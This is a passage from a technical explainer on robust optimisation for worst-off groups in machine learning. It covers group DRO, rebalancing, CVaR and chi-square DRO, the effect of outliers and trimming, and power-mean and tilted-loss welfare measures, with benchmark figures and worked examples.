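On Waterbirds the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by only about one point. Setting $C$ to 4 on Waterbirds overcorrected, and performance on the larger groups began to decline.

### Simpler rivals

Group DRO adjusts its weights throughout training. Rebalancing is simpler because the designer fixes the weights in advance, usually by sampling equally often from every group. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods after tuning both, and the table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

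| Dataset | ERM | Rebalancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the image datasets, rebalancing achieved most of what group DRO did. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it gave the rarest group too much weight. Rebalancing gives smaller groups more weight even if they are easy to learn, whereas group DRO gives more weight to groups on which the model is doing badly.

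When the loss is convex, some choice of fixed weights always matches group DRO. In the two-group example, equal weights lead to group DRO's answer of 0. If the loss isn't convex, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example in which group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting gives 1.0. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

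Later comparisons have made rebalancing look stronger. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists results for several methods on four image benchmarks, many of them taken from earlier papers. Group DRO and rebalancing were within two percentage points in worst-group accuracy on all four benchmarks and tied on one. Group DRO's listed accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.6%, far below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, so set-up and tuning evidently matter as much as the choice between these two methods.

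Park and colleagues' own method keeps the worst-group loss and adds a term that discourages the model from relying on differences within a class, such as the background behind birds of the same kind. It reached 91.2% on Waterbirds, the highest figure in their comparison, and 91.4% on CelebA, which ties with another recent method and is 2.4 points above plain group DRO.

Another rival is last-layer retraining, in which a designer first trains a model with ERM and then retrains only its final layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. The method assumes that the earlier layers have already learned to detect both the bird and the background, and that the final layer just gives the background too much weight. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that the method's developers matched the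 performance of methods such as group DRO using a balanced dataset a quarter the size of the original training data.

### A test with eight images per group

Most of these results come from datasets in which even the small groups have hundreds of training examples. Delzer and Bender studied what happens when data are much scarcer, as they often are in medicine. They built eight datasets of 1,000 images each. Every small group had eight images for training and two for validation, when a designer compares versions of a model and picks one. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was larger and less unbalanced.

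The nine datasets included artificial squares, smiling faces and breast cancer tissue. In the cancer dataset, the shortcut was a colour difference between images from two hospitals. The researchers trained a small neural network with ERM on each dataset, then applied each method to the trained model. The averages below cover all nine datasets.

| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM alone | 22% |
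| Last-layer retraining | 36% |
| Group DRO | 48% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 63% |

Group DRO improved the worst group's accuracy on eight of the nine datasets and beat last-layer retraining on seven, but its results varied widely. On one version of the cancer dataset, it raised worst-group accuracy from 42% to 76%, the best result of any method. On a version of the blond-hair task, accuracy rose only from 38% to 39%.

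Counterfactual knowledge distillation works without group labels. It alters each image just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. This produces new examples of the cases where the shortcut fails.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. The researchers replaced the human expert with a teacher model they had trained on a balanced version of the data, so the winning method had access to knowledge that group DRO lacked. Bender also helped develop that method. Group DRO normally trains a model from the start, but here it had to repair one that had often already memorised the small groups, so there was little loss left to reduce. Last-layer retraining had a similar problem because on most datasets it reused 32 images from the original training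 data, whereas its developers recommend using new ones.

A developer who has only a few validation examples from a group may be unable to tell whether group DRO has helped that group. With two images, measured accuracy on the group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a poor model may get both right by luck. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem on Waterbirds by building a validation set with far more images from the small groups than an ordinary sample would contain, and they warned that tuning would be harder without one.

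### Wrong, noisy and missing labels

Group DRO protects people only through the average loss of their assigned group. If the group labels omit the characteristic that matters, people who share it may fare badly without ever being counted as the worst-off group.

Approximate labels can be useful. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment, replacing the label for whether a person was male with a related one, whether the person wore lipstick, and four mostly irrelevant ones, such as whether the person wore glasses. Together with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy, measured on the original four groups, was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. A designer who is unsure which characteristic matters can therefore include several candidates, although each extra characteristic divides the data into smaller groups with noisier averages.

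Getting group labels automatically is harder. *Just Train Twice* trains one model with ERM, treats the examples it gets wrong as stand-ins for the small groups, and gives them more weight when training a second model. Delzer and Bender used a tool that maps which parts of each image influenced the model's answer, then clusters images with similar maps. The tool worked almost perfectly on the artificial squares but produced no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On the blond-hair task it tended to sort faces by background colour instead of gender, and on one version of the cancer task it found images with a black bar across them.

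On a version of the smiling task, the tool placed 30 images in a group that really had ten members, and only six of the 30 belonged there. On the version of the cancer task where group DRO had done best, about a third of the labels in two of the four groups were wrong. With those labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 76% to 39%, slightly below that of the uncorrected model.

Label errors don't explain every difference. On the smiling task, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 5% with the correct labels and 41% with the faulty ones. The errors are unlikely to have improved accuracy. More likely, the two validation images led the researchers to choose a worse model when the labels were correct. A designer who has no trustworthy labels can instead minimise the loss of the worst-off share of people, whoever they turn out to be.

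### Pictures, problems and patients

Many of the groups in these benchmarks are types of image rather than groups of people, and mistaking a gull over a forest for a landbird harms nobody. Even in CelebA, which contains photos of people, the groups combine a personal characteristic (gender) with the correct answer (hair colour). A model that labelled every man dark-haired would be right about most men and wrong about every blond man, so its accuracy for men as a whole would hide the failure.

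The benchmarks also involve little conflict between groups. A model that relies on the bird can classify all four Waterbirds groups correctly, which helps to explain why early-stopped group DRO lowered average accuracy by only one to three points across the three datasets. Better image recognition doesn't remove the conflict when people need different answers from a model that must treat them alike, or prefer different replies from the same chatbot. High scores on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence of how much would be lost by using group DRO in such cases.

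#### Difficulty groups in language models

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied group DRO to groups of mathematics problems rather than people. They trained language models on about 14,000 problems. The models attempted each problem several times, and training reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. Ordinarily every problem counts equally, so much of the training goes to problems that the model can already solve.

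The researchers grouped problems by how often the model had recently solved them. They multiplied each problem's weight in training by the exponential of its group's recent average loss, which is essentially step 2 of the algorithm above. As the model improved, problems moved into easier groups and the weight shifted to those that remained difficult.

They tested this on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. In a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary training, 37.7% with a standard form of group DRO and 39.6% with the researchers' version.

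Here, focusing on the worst-off group also improved overall performance. This is less surprising than it would be with people, because practice on hard problems can teach a model skills that help with other problems. Giving more weight to a badly served group of people wouldn't necessarily benefit everyone else.

#### Patients who had different tests

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) groups patients by which tests they have had, because a model has less information about some patients than about others.

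One of their datasets covers 17,005 adults in a US health survey, and the task is to predict cardiovascular disease. Using only the measurements that everyone had, group DRO reached a worst-group loss of 0.523, compared with 0.551 for ERM and 0.548 for the researchers' own method, which used all of each person's measurements. For 920 heart patients at four hospitals, group DRO on the shared measurements again did slightly better than ERM (0.619 against 0.628). But the researchers' method reached 0.561 on these patients, so discarding the measurements that some hospitals lacked raised the worst-group loss by more than group DRO had lowered it.

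Sometimes no measurement is available for every group. The third dataset contains 128,680 breast-exam records in groups of 65 to 73,040, and no imaging view appears in every group. The new method converts each group's tests into a common form and passes them to a shared predictor. It also compares groups by excess loss, because a group with uninformative tests can have a high loss that more training would not lower.

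On the breast-exam records, the method had a worst-group loss of 1.05, while three other methods that handle different sets of tests had losses between 2.4 and 3.7. But one of those three had a higher worst-group accuracy, 64.5% against 62.2%. The loss used in these experiments penalises confident mistakes heavily, whereas accuracy counts every mistake equally, so which method best protects the worst-off patients depends partly on how much harm a confident mistake does.

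#### Protecting a group and its members' privacy

A small group may have particular reason to worry about privacy, and the usual technique for private training conflicts with group DRO. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the finished model, typically by capping each example's influence during training and adding random noise. But group DRO often has to give examples from a small group more influence, and the cap can cancel the extra weight.

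Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, avoid this by drawing more examples from the worst-off groups instead of giving each example more influence. They adjust the caps to keep the privacy guarantee the same for every group. The guarantee covers a person's data but not their group membership. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

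| Dataset | Ordinary private training | Private training with larger weights | Private training with more frequent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 20.4 | 62.8 | 75.2 |
| CelebA | 16.7 | 28.3 | 64.4 |
| Bank fraud | 0.9 | 44.9 | 46.3 |

The sampling method also had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets, with each group counted equally. Privacy still limits how much an extremely small group can influence the model, no matter how the designer samples it.

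The bank-fraud result needs a different interpretation from the others because the groups with high loss are not the people harmed. Its four groups combine age (under or over 50) with whether a case is fraudulent. Ordinary private training classified almost everything as legitimate, so accuracy was very low in the fraudulent groups. The undetected fraud harms the bank or the victims, not the fraudsters. Group DRO produced a more useful fraud detector here, but it protects the worst-off people only when each group's loss measures harm to that group's own members.

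## Minimising the loss of the worst-off share when groups are unknown

Designers often lack the labels that group DRO needs. Hashimoto and colleagues note that services such as speech recognition often don't have their users' demographic details, and that it may be unclear beforehand which groups need protection. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids the problem because it needs only each person's loss.

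### Choosing the fraction

CVaR at fraction α is the mean loss of the worst-off fraction α of people. With a thousand people and α = 10%, it is the average of the 100 largest losses. Under system P from the earlier table, the worst-off 100 are the ten people who lose 40 each and the 90 who lose 2 each. Their losses total 580, so the CVaR is 5.8. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk and superquantile, as Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) note in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*.

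| Statistic | P | Q | R | S | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.48 | 2.08 | 9 | 10 | P |
| CVaR, worst-off 10% | 5.8 | 2.8 | 9 | 10 | Q |
| CVaR, worst-off 1% | 40 | 10 | 9 | 10 | R |

At a fraction of 100%, CVaR equals the mean, and it approaches the maximum as the fraction shrinks. P has the lowest CVaR at fractions above 40%, Q from about 1.1% to 40%, and R below about 1.1%. Choosing the fraction is therefore a moral decision as well as a technical one. A designer who sets it at 10% would choose Q, accepting a loss of 10 for ten people to keep everyone else's at 2, while setting it at 1% would favour R and avoid that trade-off. The fraction needn't be exact, though, because Q has the lowest CVaR over such a wide range.

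The fraction also affects what a model learns. In the earlier two-group example, minimising CVaR at 50% gives an answer of −0.6, compared with −0.8 for ERM. At 20% or less, the answer is 0, the same as group DRO's, but the designer doesn't have to identify who is in the minority.

### A guarantee for groups nobody has named

No set of 100 people can have a higher average loss than the worst-off 100. A larger set can't either, because it must include others who are no worse off than those 100. Under system Q, where CVaR at 10% is 2.8, every group of at least 100 people therefore has an average loss of at most 2.8. This includes groups such as speakers of a dialect or people with an unrecorded medical condition. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) states the general rule that any group with a share of at least α has an average loss no higher than CVaR at α.

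CVaR is a form of DRO that allows every reweighting in which no person gets more than 1/α times their ordinary weight. When α is 10%, the cap is ten times, which is just enough to put all the weight on any group that makes up a tenth of the population. The ten people who fare worst under Q lose 10 each, but they are only 1% of the population. Putting all the weight on them would take 100 times their ordinary weight, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

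Protecting smaller groups takes more data. According to the same paper, estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about 1/α times as many examples in the worst case, or 100 times as many for the worst-off 1%.

Training doesn't require sorting people at every step, because CVaR has an equivalent form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\right\}$$

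Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over people, and $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a person's loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. The best threshold is the loss at the edge of the worst-off share. For P, with a worst-off share of 10%, it is 2. Ten people have losses 38 above that, which averages 0.38 over all thousand people. Dividing by 0.1 gives 3.8, and adding the threshold gives 5.8 again. A designer can adjust $\eta$ and the model's parameters together.

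Ignoring losses below the threshold distorts a model's probabilities. Löhr and colleagues give an example where one outcome has a true probability of 80%. With a threshold of 0.5 and logarithmic loss, the best prediction is about 61%. Lowering the prediction from 80% to 61% adds no penalty when the likely outcome occurs, because that loss stays under the threshold, and it reduces the large loss when the unlikely outcome occurs. A doctor who took the 61% for a true probability would underestimate how likely the outcome is.

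### The chi-square version

Hashimoto and colleagues use a different permitted set. Instead of capping each person's weight, they limit how far the weights as a whole can move. If $w_i$ is the multiplier on person $i$'s ordinary weight, and the multipliers average 1, the chi-square divergence is the average of $(w_i-1)^2$. The permitted set is a "ball" containing every reweighting whose divergence is at most $r$. To protect every group with a share of at least $\alpha_{\min}$, they set the radius at:

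$$r=\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\right)^2$$

If the smallest group makes up 10% of the population, the ball's radius is 81. The highest mean loss within this ball is provably at least as high as the average loss of every group at least that large, so reducing it limits the harm to all of them.

The radius is larger than it has to be. Putting all the weight on a 10% group gives a divergence of only 9, while a radius of 81 lets all the weight fall on about 1.2% of people. A designer who wants to protect groups of 10% or more could end up with either Q or R, depending on the radius. With a radius of 81, the chi-square losses of P, Q, R and S are 36.4, 9.2, 9 and 10, so R is narrowly the best. With a radius of 9, they are 13.1, 4.5, 9 and 10, so Q is the best by a wide margin.

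The equivalent form for training resembles the one for CVaR:

$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\right\},\qquad C=\sqrt{1+r}$$

The constant comes from *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021). Hashimoto and colleagues use a slightly larger one, which gives a looser but still valid bound. People with losses below $\eta$ again add nothing, but the formula squares everyone else's excess over $\eta$, so someone 4 units above the threshold adds 16 times as much to the average as someone 1 unit above it. In practice, the designer can fix $\eta$, train the model to minimise the average squared excess, and then repeat with other values of $\eta$.

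Hashimoto and colleagues first tried this on their simulation of disparity amplification, in which ERM drove one of two equal groups away. With the chi-square method, accuracy stayed at about 80%. In a further test, a group that had shrunk to 1% of users still got 75% accuracy. They also prove that a group's share stays above $\alpha_{\min}$ if the worst-case loss stays below a certain threshold in every round. This threshold depends on how readily users leave, which a company would find hard to verify.

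### An autocomplete test with two dialects

The same researchers then tested the method with people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They had 366,361 tweets, which earlier work had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They built five training sets, with the share of African-American English ranging from 10% to 90%, and trained two simple language models on each, one with ERM and one with chi-square DRO.

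Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with the help of one of the ten models. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. With 50 people for each combination of model and dialect, the experiment produced 1,000 responses. The researchers used these in their retention equation to simulate repeated rounds of retraining.

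In the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 with ERM to 4.0 with DRO, and retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for the majority dialect. Oddly, the minority ended up more satisfied than the majority. Comments from the crowdworkers suggest that they valued help with slang more than with common words, a preference the training loss didn't reflect.

This is encouraging evidence that a designer can help a minority without labelling it during training. But the researchers assigned people to a dialect rather than recruiting people who speak it, and someone copying another person's slang may want different help from someone writing their own. They also simulated people's departures over time.

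### Outliers look like neglected people

A method that concentrates on large losses will also concentrate on mistakes in the data. If someone records a healthy patient as ill, a good model will predict that the patient is healthy and incur a large loss. The method can't use loss alone to distinguish that record from a correct record of a patient for whom the model predicts poorly. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could both protect unknown groups and resist such outliers.

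Zhai and colleagues showed how much outliers can harm DRO, using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, with 5,049 training examples. Both CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ERM and fluctuated wildly during training. The researchers then removed the 200 examples that an ERM model fitted worst, retrained the model, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both forms of DRO were accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, both became inaccurate and unstable again, while ERM got only slightly worse.

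Their remedy, DORO, leaves out a small fraction of the examples with the largest losses at each training step and applies CVaR or chi-square DRO to the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CelebA is the hair-colour task from the group DRO experiments, here with 16 overlapping groups. In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with trimming | Chi-square | Chi-square with trimming |
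|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

Trimming helped in every case, though some of the gains were smaller than the margins of error. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95% with ERM to about 83% with untrimmed CVaR. The best fraction for trimmed training there was about 25%, but the smallest group made up only 0.8% of the data, so the formal guarantee didn't cover the groups that most needed it.

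For every method, the researchers still used group labels on the validation data to decide which version of the model to keep. They tried several ways of choosing without labels and found none satisfactory.

Trimming can also remove the people CVaR is meant to protect. If a designer discards the largest 1% of losses in the four-system table, the calculation leaves out the ten worst-off people. CVaR for the worst-off 10% of those who remain is 1.91 under P and 2 under Q, so the designer would choose P, under which the ten people lose 40 each. No one can tell from the losses alone whether those ten are data errors or people in trouble, so someone has to look at the individual cases.

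If extreme losses are common, they can cause instability even when the records are perfectly accurate. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues prove in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) that one observation can then change which model has the lowest measured CVaR, even when one model is clearly best for the whole population. They propose capping extreme losses, splitting the data into blocks and taking the median of the blocks' averages. This makes the estimate steadier but again gives less weight to extreme harm.

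#### Newer defences against outliers

In *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) extend trimming to models that predict how long patients will survive. Trimming is harder in these models because each patient's loss depends on comparisons with other patients. The researchers corrupted a small share of the survival times in two medical datasets and measured how often each model correctly ranked pairs of patients by survival, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

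On breast cancer data, linear models scored 0.50 for the worst-off group with standard training, 0.57 with chi-square DRO and 0.61 with the new method. On the second dataset, the scores were 0.62, 0.63 and 0.63, which are too close to tell apart given the variation between runs. The new method's predicted survival probabilities were less accurate than the standard model's on that dataset.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue against starting from CVaR and its relatives because they amplify outliers. They treat errors in the training data and later changes in the population as separate problems. For the later changes, they allow shifts that move examples a limited average distance, rather than shifts that concentrate weight on a few examples. If a fraction ε of the training data is corrupt, the method's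 error grows in proportion to √ε, so four times as much corruption doubles it. The proof covers only fairly simple models, and limiting the distance does not provide CVaR's guarantee, which covers every group above a given size.

The problem still arises in language-model training. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses DRO to help one model learn from several others, and has to add protections against noisy signals for the same reason.

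### When losses vary within groups

CVaR bounds the loss of every large enough group, but the bound can be far too high. The bound works best when everyone in a group has a similar loss, because the worst-off share then consists of one or two whole groups. If losses vary widely within groups, the worst-off share is a mixture of people with high losses from all the groups.

Classification errors are an extreme case. Under zero-one loss, a person's loss is 1 if the model is wrong about them and 0 if it is right. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of people in every group. The worst-off 10% are then the people it gets wrong, so CVaR over that 10% is 1, although every group's average loss is 0.1.

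Worse, a model that treats a minority badly may then score better on CVaR. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority. Model A makes 40 errors, all in the minority. Model B makes 50, with 5 in the minority and 45 in the majority, which is 5% of each group. CVaR for the worst-off 10% is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. A therefore scores better, as it does on the mean, because only the total number of errors affects the result.

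Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for a family of reweighting sets that includes the chi-square ball. With zero-one loss, DRO ranks classifiers in the same order as ERM, except that it can't distinguish between those whose worst-case loss has reached 1. Measuring a finished classifier's zero-one DRO loss therefore gives no information beyond its ordinary error rate.

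Engineers train with smoother losses, which also reflect how confident a wrong answer was. Hu and colleagues show that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DRO can still lead to the same classifications as ERM. With limited data, its solution matches what ERM could produce with a steeper loss function, which penalises large errors more and is therefore more sensitive to outliers. Zhai and colleagues' gains on CelebA show that DRO can still help a real network's worst-off groups, although this isn't guaranteed.

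### Narrowing the set of reweightings

Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to reweighting each example separately. They propose reweighting only whole categories specified by the designer. On a letter-recognition dataset, error under the least favourable permitted mix of subcategories was 52% for ERM, 60% for ordinary DRO and 43% for the category version. But the category version nearly doubled the ordinary error rate, from 17.5% to 34.2%, and it again requires labels.

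*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) similarly objects that general-purpose balls include changes unrelated to fairness between demographic groups, such as arbitrary changes to the features of people within a group. The paper instead varies only the groups' shares.

Other researchers look for a middle course between naming every group and naming none:

- *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) learns groups from attributes that seem relevant to fairness, then reduces the loss of the worst-off one. The learned groups need not match any that people would recognise, so the researchers check the results on separately defined groups.
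- Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, keep named groups but also allow for the possibility that a group's training examples don't represent it well. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is ten times as large for a group of 50 as for one of 5,000.
- Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, apply the idea of CVaR to groups instead of people, by minimising the average loss of the worst-off fraction of groups. With 20 groups and a fraction of 10%, no group can receive more than half the weight, so one group with faulty data can't take over the training.

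Each of these methods needs some knowledge of which differences between people matter. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their label-free method for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it singles out may not belong to the groups that have historically suffered discrimination.

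## Statistics between the mean and the maximum

CVaR counts everyone in the worst-off share equally and ignores everyone else. Other statistics have no cut-off and give more weight to larger losses. Economists test such statistics with the transfer principle, which Arthur Pigou set out in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920. It holds that shifting some loss from a worse-off person to a better-off one should never make the overall judgement worse, provided the shift doesn't reverse their order. For example, if one person loses 9 and another loses 3, shifting one unit of loss from the first to the second leaves them at 8 and 4, which should not be judged worse.

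### What the transfer principle requires

Under the strict form of the principle, every such transfer is an improvement. The mean, the maximum and CVaR meet only the weak form. A transfer leaves the total unchanged, so the mean stays the same. The maximum improves only when the transfer relieves the worst-off person, and transfers within the worst-off share do not change CVaR.

Counting the people whose loss exceeds a threshold fails even the weak form. Suppose the threshold is 5 and two people lose 7 and 4.5, so the count is one. If one unit of loss moves from the first person to the second, they lose 6 and 5.5, and the count rises to two.

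Worst-group loss can also fail when the transfer is between individuals. The worst-off group may include someone who loses only 1, while a group with a lower average loss includes someone who loses 50. Moving a unit of loss from the second person to the first raises the worst-off group's average, which is the worst-group loss.

The principle covers only one-for-one exchanges. In the four-system table, moving from P to Q adds three units of loss for every unit it relieves, so a person who accepts the principle can still choose either system. Settling such cases requires a statistic with a particular degree of inequality aversion.

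### Power means

A power mean has a parameter $p$ that sets this degree. If $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population and $L_g$ is its loss, the weighted power mean is:

$$M_p=\Big(\sum_g w_g L_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

For P at $p=2$, squaring the losses gives 1, 4 and 1,600. Their weighted average is 17.26, and the square root of that is about 4.2.

| Power | P | Q | R | S | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
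| 1 (the mean) | 1.48 | 2.08 | 9 | 10 | P |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 9 | 10 | Q |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.3 | 9 | 10 | Q |
| 50 | 36.5 | 9.1 | 9 | 10 | R |
| Infinity (the maximum) | 40 | 10 | 9 | 10 | R |

The choice switches from P to Q near $p=1.4$, but from Q to R only near $p=44$. The second figure is so high because the ten people are only 1% of the population. At high powers, Q's score is roughly $10 \times 0.01^{1/p}$, which approaches 10 slowly as $p$ grows. If the three groups counted equally, the choice would switch from Q to R at about $p=10$.

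For any finite $p$ above 1, power means satisfy the strict transfer principle. A small increase in one person's loss counts in proportion to the person's current loss raised to the power $p-1$. At $p=2$, a small increase for someone who loses 10 counts five times as much as the same increase for someone who loses 2. At $p=3$, it counts 25 times as much.

### The axioms behind power means

Many formulas increase the weight on large losses, so a designer might wonder why this one deserves attention. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives it from conditions that a statistic might reasonably meet:

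1. Raising someone's loss, and nobody else's, raises the total judgement.
2. It doesn't matter which person has which loss.
3. Tiny changes in losses don't cause jumps in the ranking.
4. If some people's losses are the same under two options, the size of those losses doesn't affect which option ranks higher.
5. Multiplying every loss by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.
6. Doubling every loss doubles the statistic.
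7. If everyone loses 1, the statistic is 1.

The first five conditions are standard in welfare economics. By a theorem of Debreu and Gorman, any statistic that meets them ranks options by a sum of powers or logarithms of the losses. Conditions 6 and 7 then fix the scale, which leaves only the power means. If we add the transfer principle for losses, $p$ must be at least 1. The maximum is a limiting case that breaks condition 1, because it ignores increases for anyone who isn't worst off.

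The fifth condition is a strong one because it assumes that zero loss has a real meaning. Suppose a different baseline adds 20 to everyone's loss under every system. The differences between the systems stay the same, but at $p=2$, P now scores 21.8 and Q scores 22.1, so P is preferred again. A designer who can't say what zero harm would be therefore has little reason to trust a particular power.

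### Why benefits need different powers

If the numbers measure benefits instead of losses, the transfer principle requires $p$ to be at most 1. A power above 1 gives extra weight to large numbers, which belong to the best-off people when the numbers are benefits, not the worst-off as with losses. At $p=0$, the power mean of benefits is their geometric mean, also called Nash welfare. At $p=-\infty$, it is the smallest benefit.

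If a designer subtracts each loss from a ceiling and maximises a power mean of the resulting benefits, the ceiling affects the choice. With a ceiling of 41, the geometric mean is 38.5 for P and 38.9 for Q, so Q is better. With a ceiling of 50, it is 48.1 for P and 47.9 for Q, so P is better. Cousins shows that every power mean behaves more like the ordinary mean as the ceiling rises. Many losses used in training have no upper limit, so there is no natural ceiling to choose. Only the mean and the maximum carry over exactly between losses and benefits.

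Losses are also easier to estimate. For $p\ge 1$, the error in the power mean is at most the largest error in any group's measured loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and each of three groups has 1,000 examples, Cousins's bound implies that a finished model's measured power mean is within 0.05 of the true one at least 95% of the time, for any such $p$.

The geometric mean of benefits has no comparable guarantee. Suppose a system always succeeds for one group and succeeds 1% of the time for another of equal size. The true geometric mean is 0.1, but a sample of 100 people from the second group has a 37% chance of containing no successes, which would make the estimate zero.

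### Measuring inequality separately

The Atkinson index, which economists use to compare income distributions, is a power mean in another form. For benefits, with $p=1-\varepsilon$, it is:

$$A_\varepsilon=1-\frac{M_{1-\varepsilon}}{M_1}$$

Suppose two people have benefits of 10 and 40. Their mean is 25 and their geometric mean is 20, so the index at $\varepsilon=1$ is 0.2. Someone with that degree of aversion to inequality would give up to 20% of the total benefit to have the rest shared equally. Multiplying the mean by one minus the index gives the power mean.

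Generalised entropy indices also compare a power mean with the ordinary mean:

$$GE_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left[\left(\frac{M_\alpha}{M_1}\right)^{\alpha}-1\right]$$

At $\alpha=2$ the index is about 3.4 for P, 0.07 for Q and zero for both R and S. It can't distinguish R from S because it measures how unequal the losses are, not how large they are. A designer would have to combine it with the mean, for example by choosing the system with the lowest mean among those whose index is below some cap.

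Such a cap causes trouble when data are limited. Cousins gives an example with one option just below the cap and another just above it. Choosing correctly requires estimating inequality with an error smaller than the distance to the cap, and as that distance shrinks, the amount of data needed grows without limit. A power mean has no cap, so a small measurement error changes the score only slightly.

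### Weighting people by rank

Rank-weighted averages, or generalised Gini averages, sort people from worst off to best off and multiply each loss by a weight that depends only on the person's position:

$$G=\sum_i v_i L_{(i)},\qquad v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots\ge v_n$$

Here $L_{(1)}$ is the largest loss, and the weights sum to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the largest loss gives the maximum. If each weight is smaller than the one before it, the weighted average satisfies the strict transfer principle.

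The ordinary Gini index gives the worst-off person twice the normal weight, and the weights fall steadily to zero for the best off. With these weights, P scores 1.95 and Q scores 2.16, so P still ranks better. Moving from P to Q adds three units of loss for each unit it relieves, so Q can rank better only if each of the ten people counts more than three times as much as each of the 900.

Rank weights break the fourth condition. Suppose three people's losses, from largest to smallest, get weights of one-half, one-third and one-sixth. One option gives two of the people losses of 9 and 1, and another gives them 6 each. If the third person loses nothing under either option, the unequal option scores better, at 4.83 against 5. If the third person loses 10 under either option, the equal option scores better, at 8 against 8.17. The third person's loss reverses the ranking even though it is the same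 under both options. A power mean with $p=2$ ranks the equal option better in both cases.

### Tilted losses

The tilted loss, also called log-sum-exp, uses exponentials in place of powers:

$$T_t=\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\sum_g w_g e^{tL_g}\Big)$$

The tilted loss becomes the mean as $t$ approaches zero and approaches the maximum as $t$ grows. Each group's influence on training is proportional to its size multiplied by $e^{tL_g}$. This resembles the weighting in the group DRO algorithm, but it uses only the current losses. The tilted loss satisfies the strict transfer principle for any positive $t$.

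Adding 20 to every loss adds 20 to the tilted loss and can't change the ranking, so the tilted loss avoids the baseline problem that affects power means. But changing the unit can change the ranking. A designer who switches from hours to minutes makes every loss 60 times as large and has to divide $t$ by 60 to keep the same degree of aversion.

A negative $t$ instead gives less weight to large losses. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) uses a negative $t$ to ignore corrupt records, and combines it with a positive $t$ across groups when the data are both noisy and unbalanced. The combination protects a small group as a whole from neglect, but the negative tilt, like trimming, can discount the members who are hurt most.

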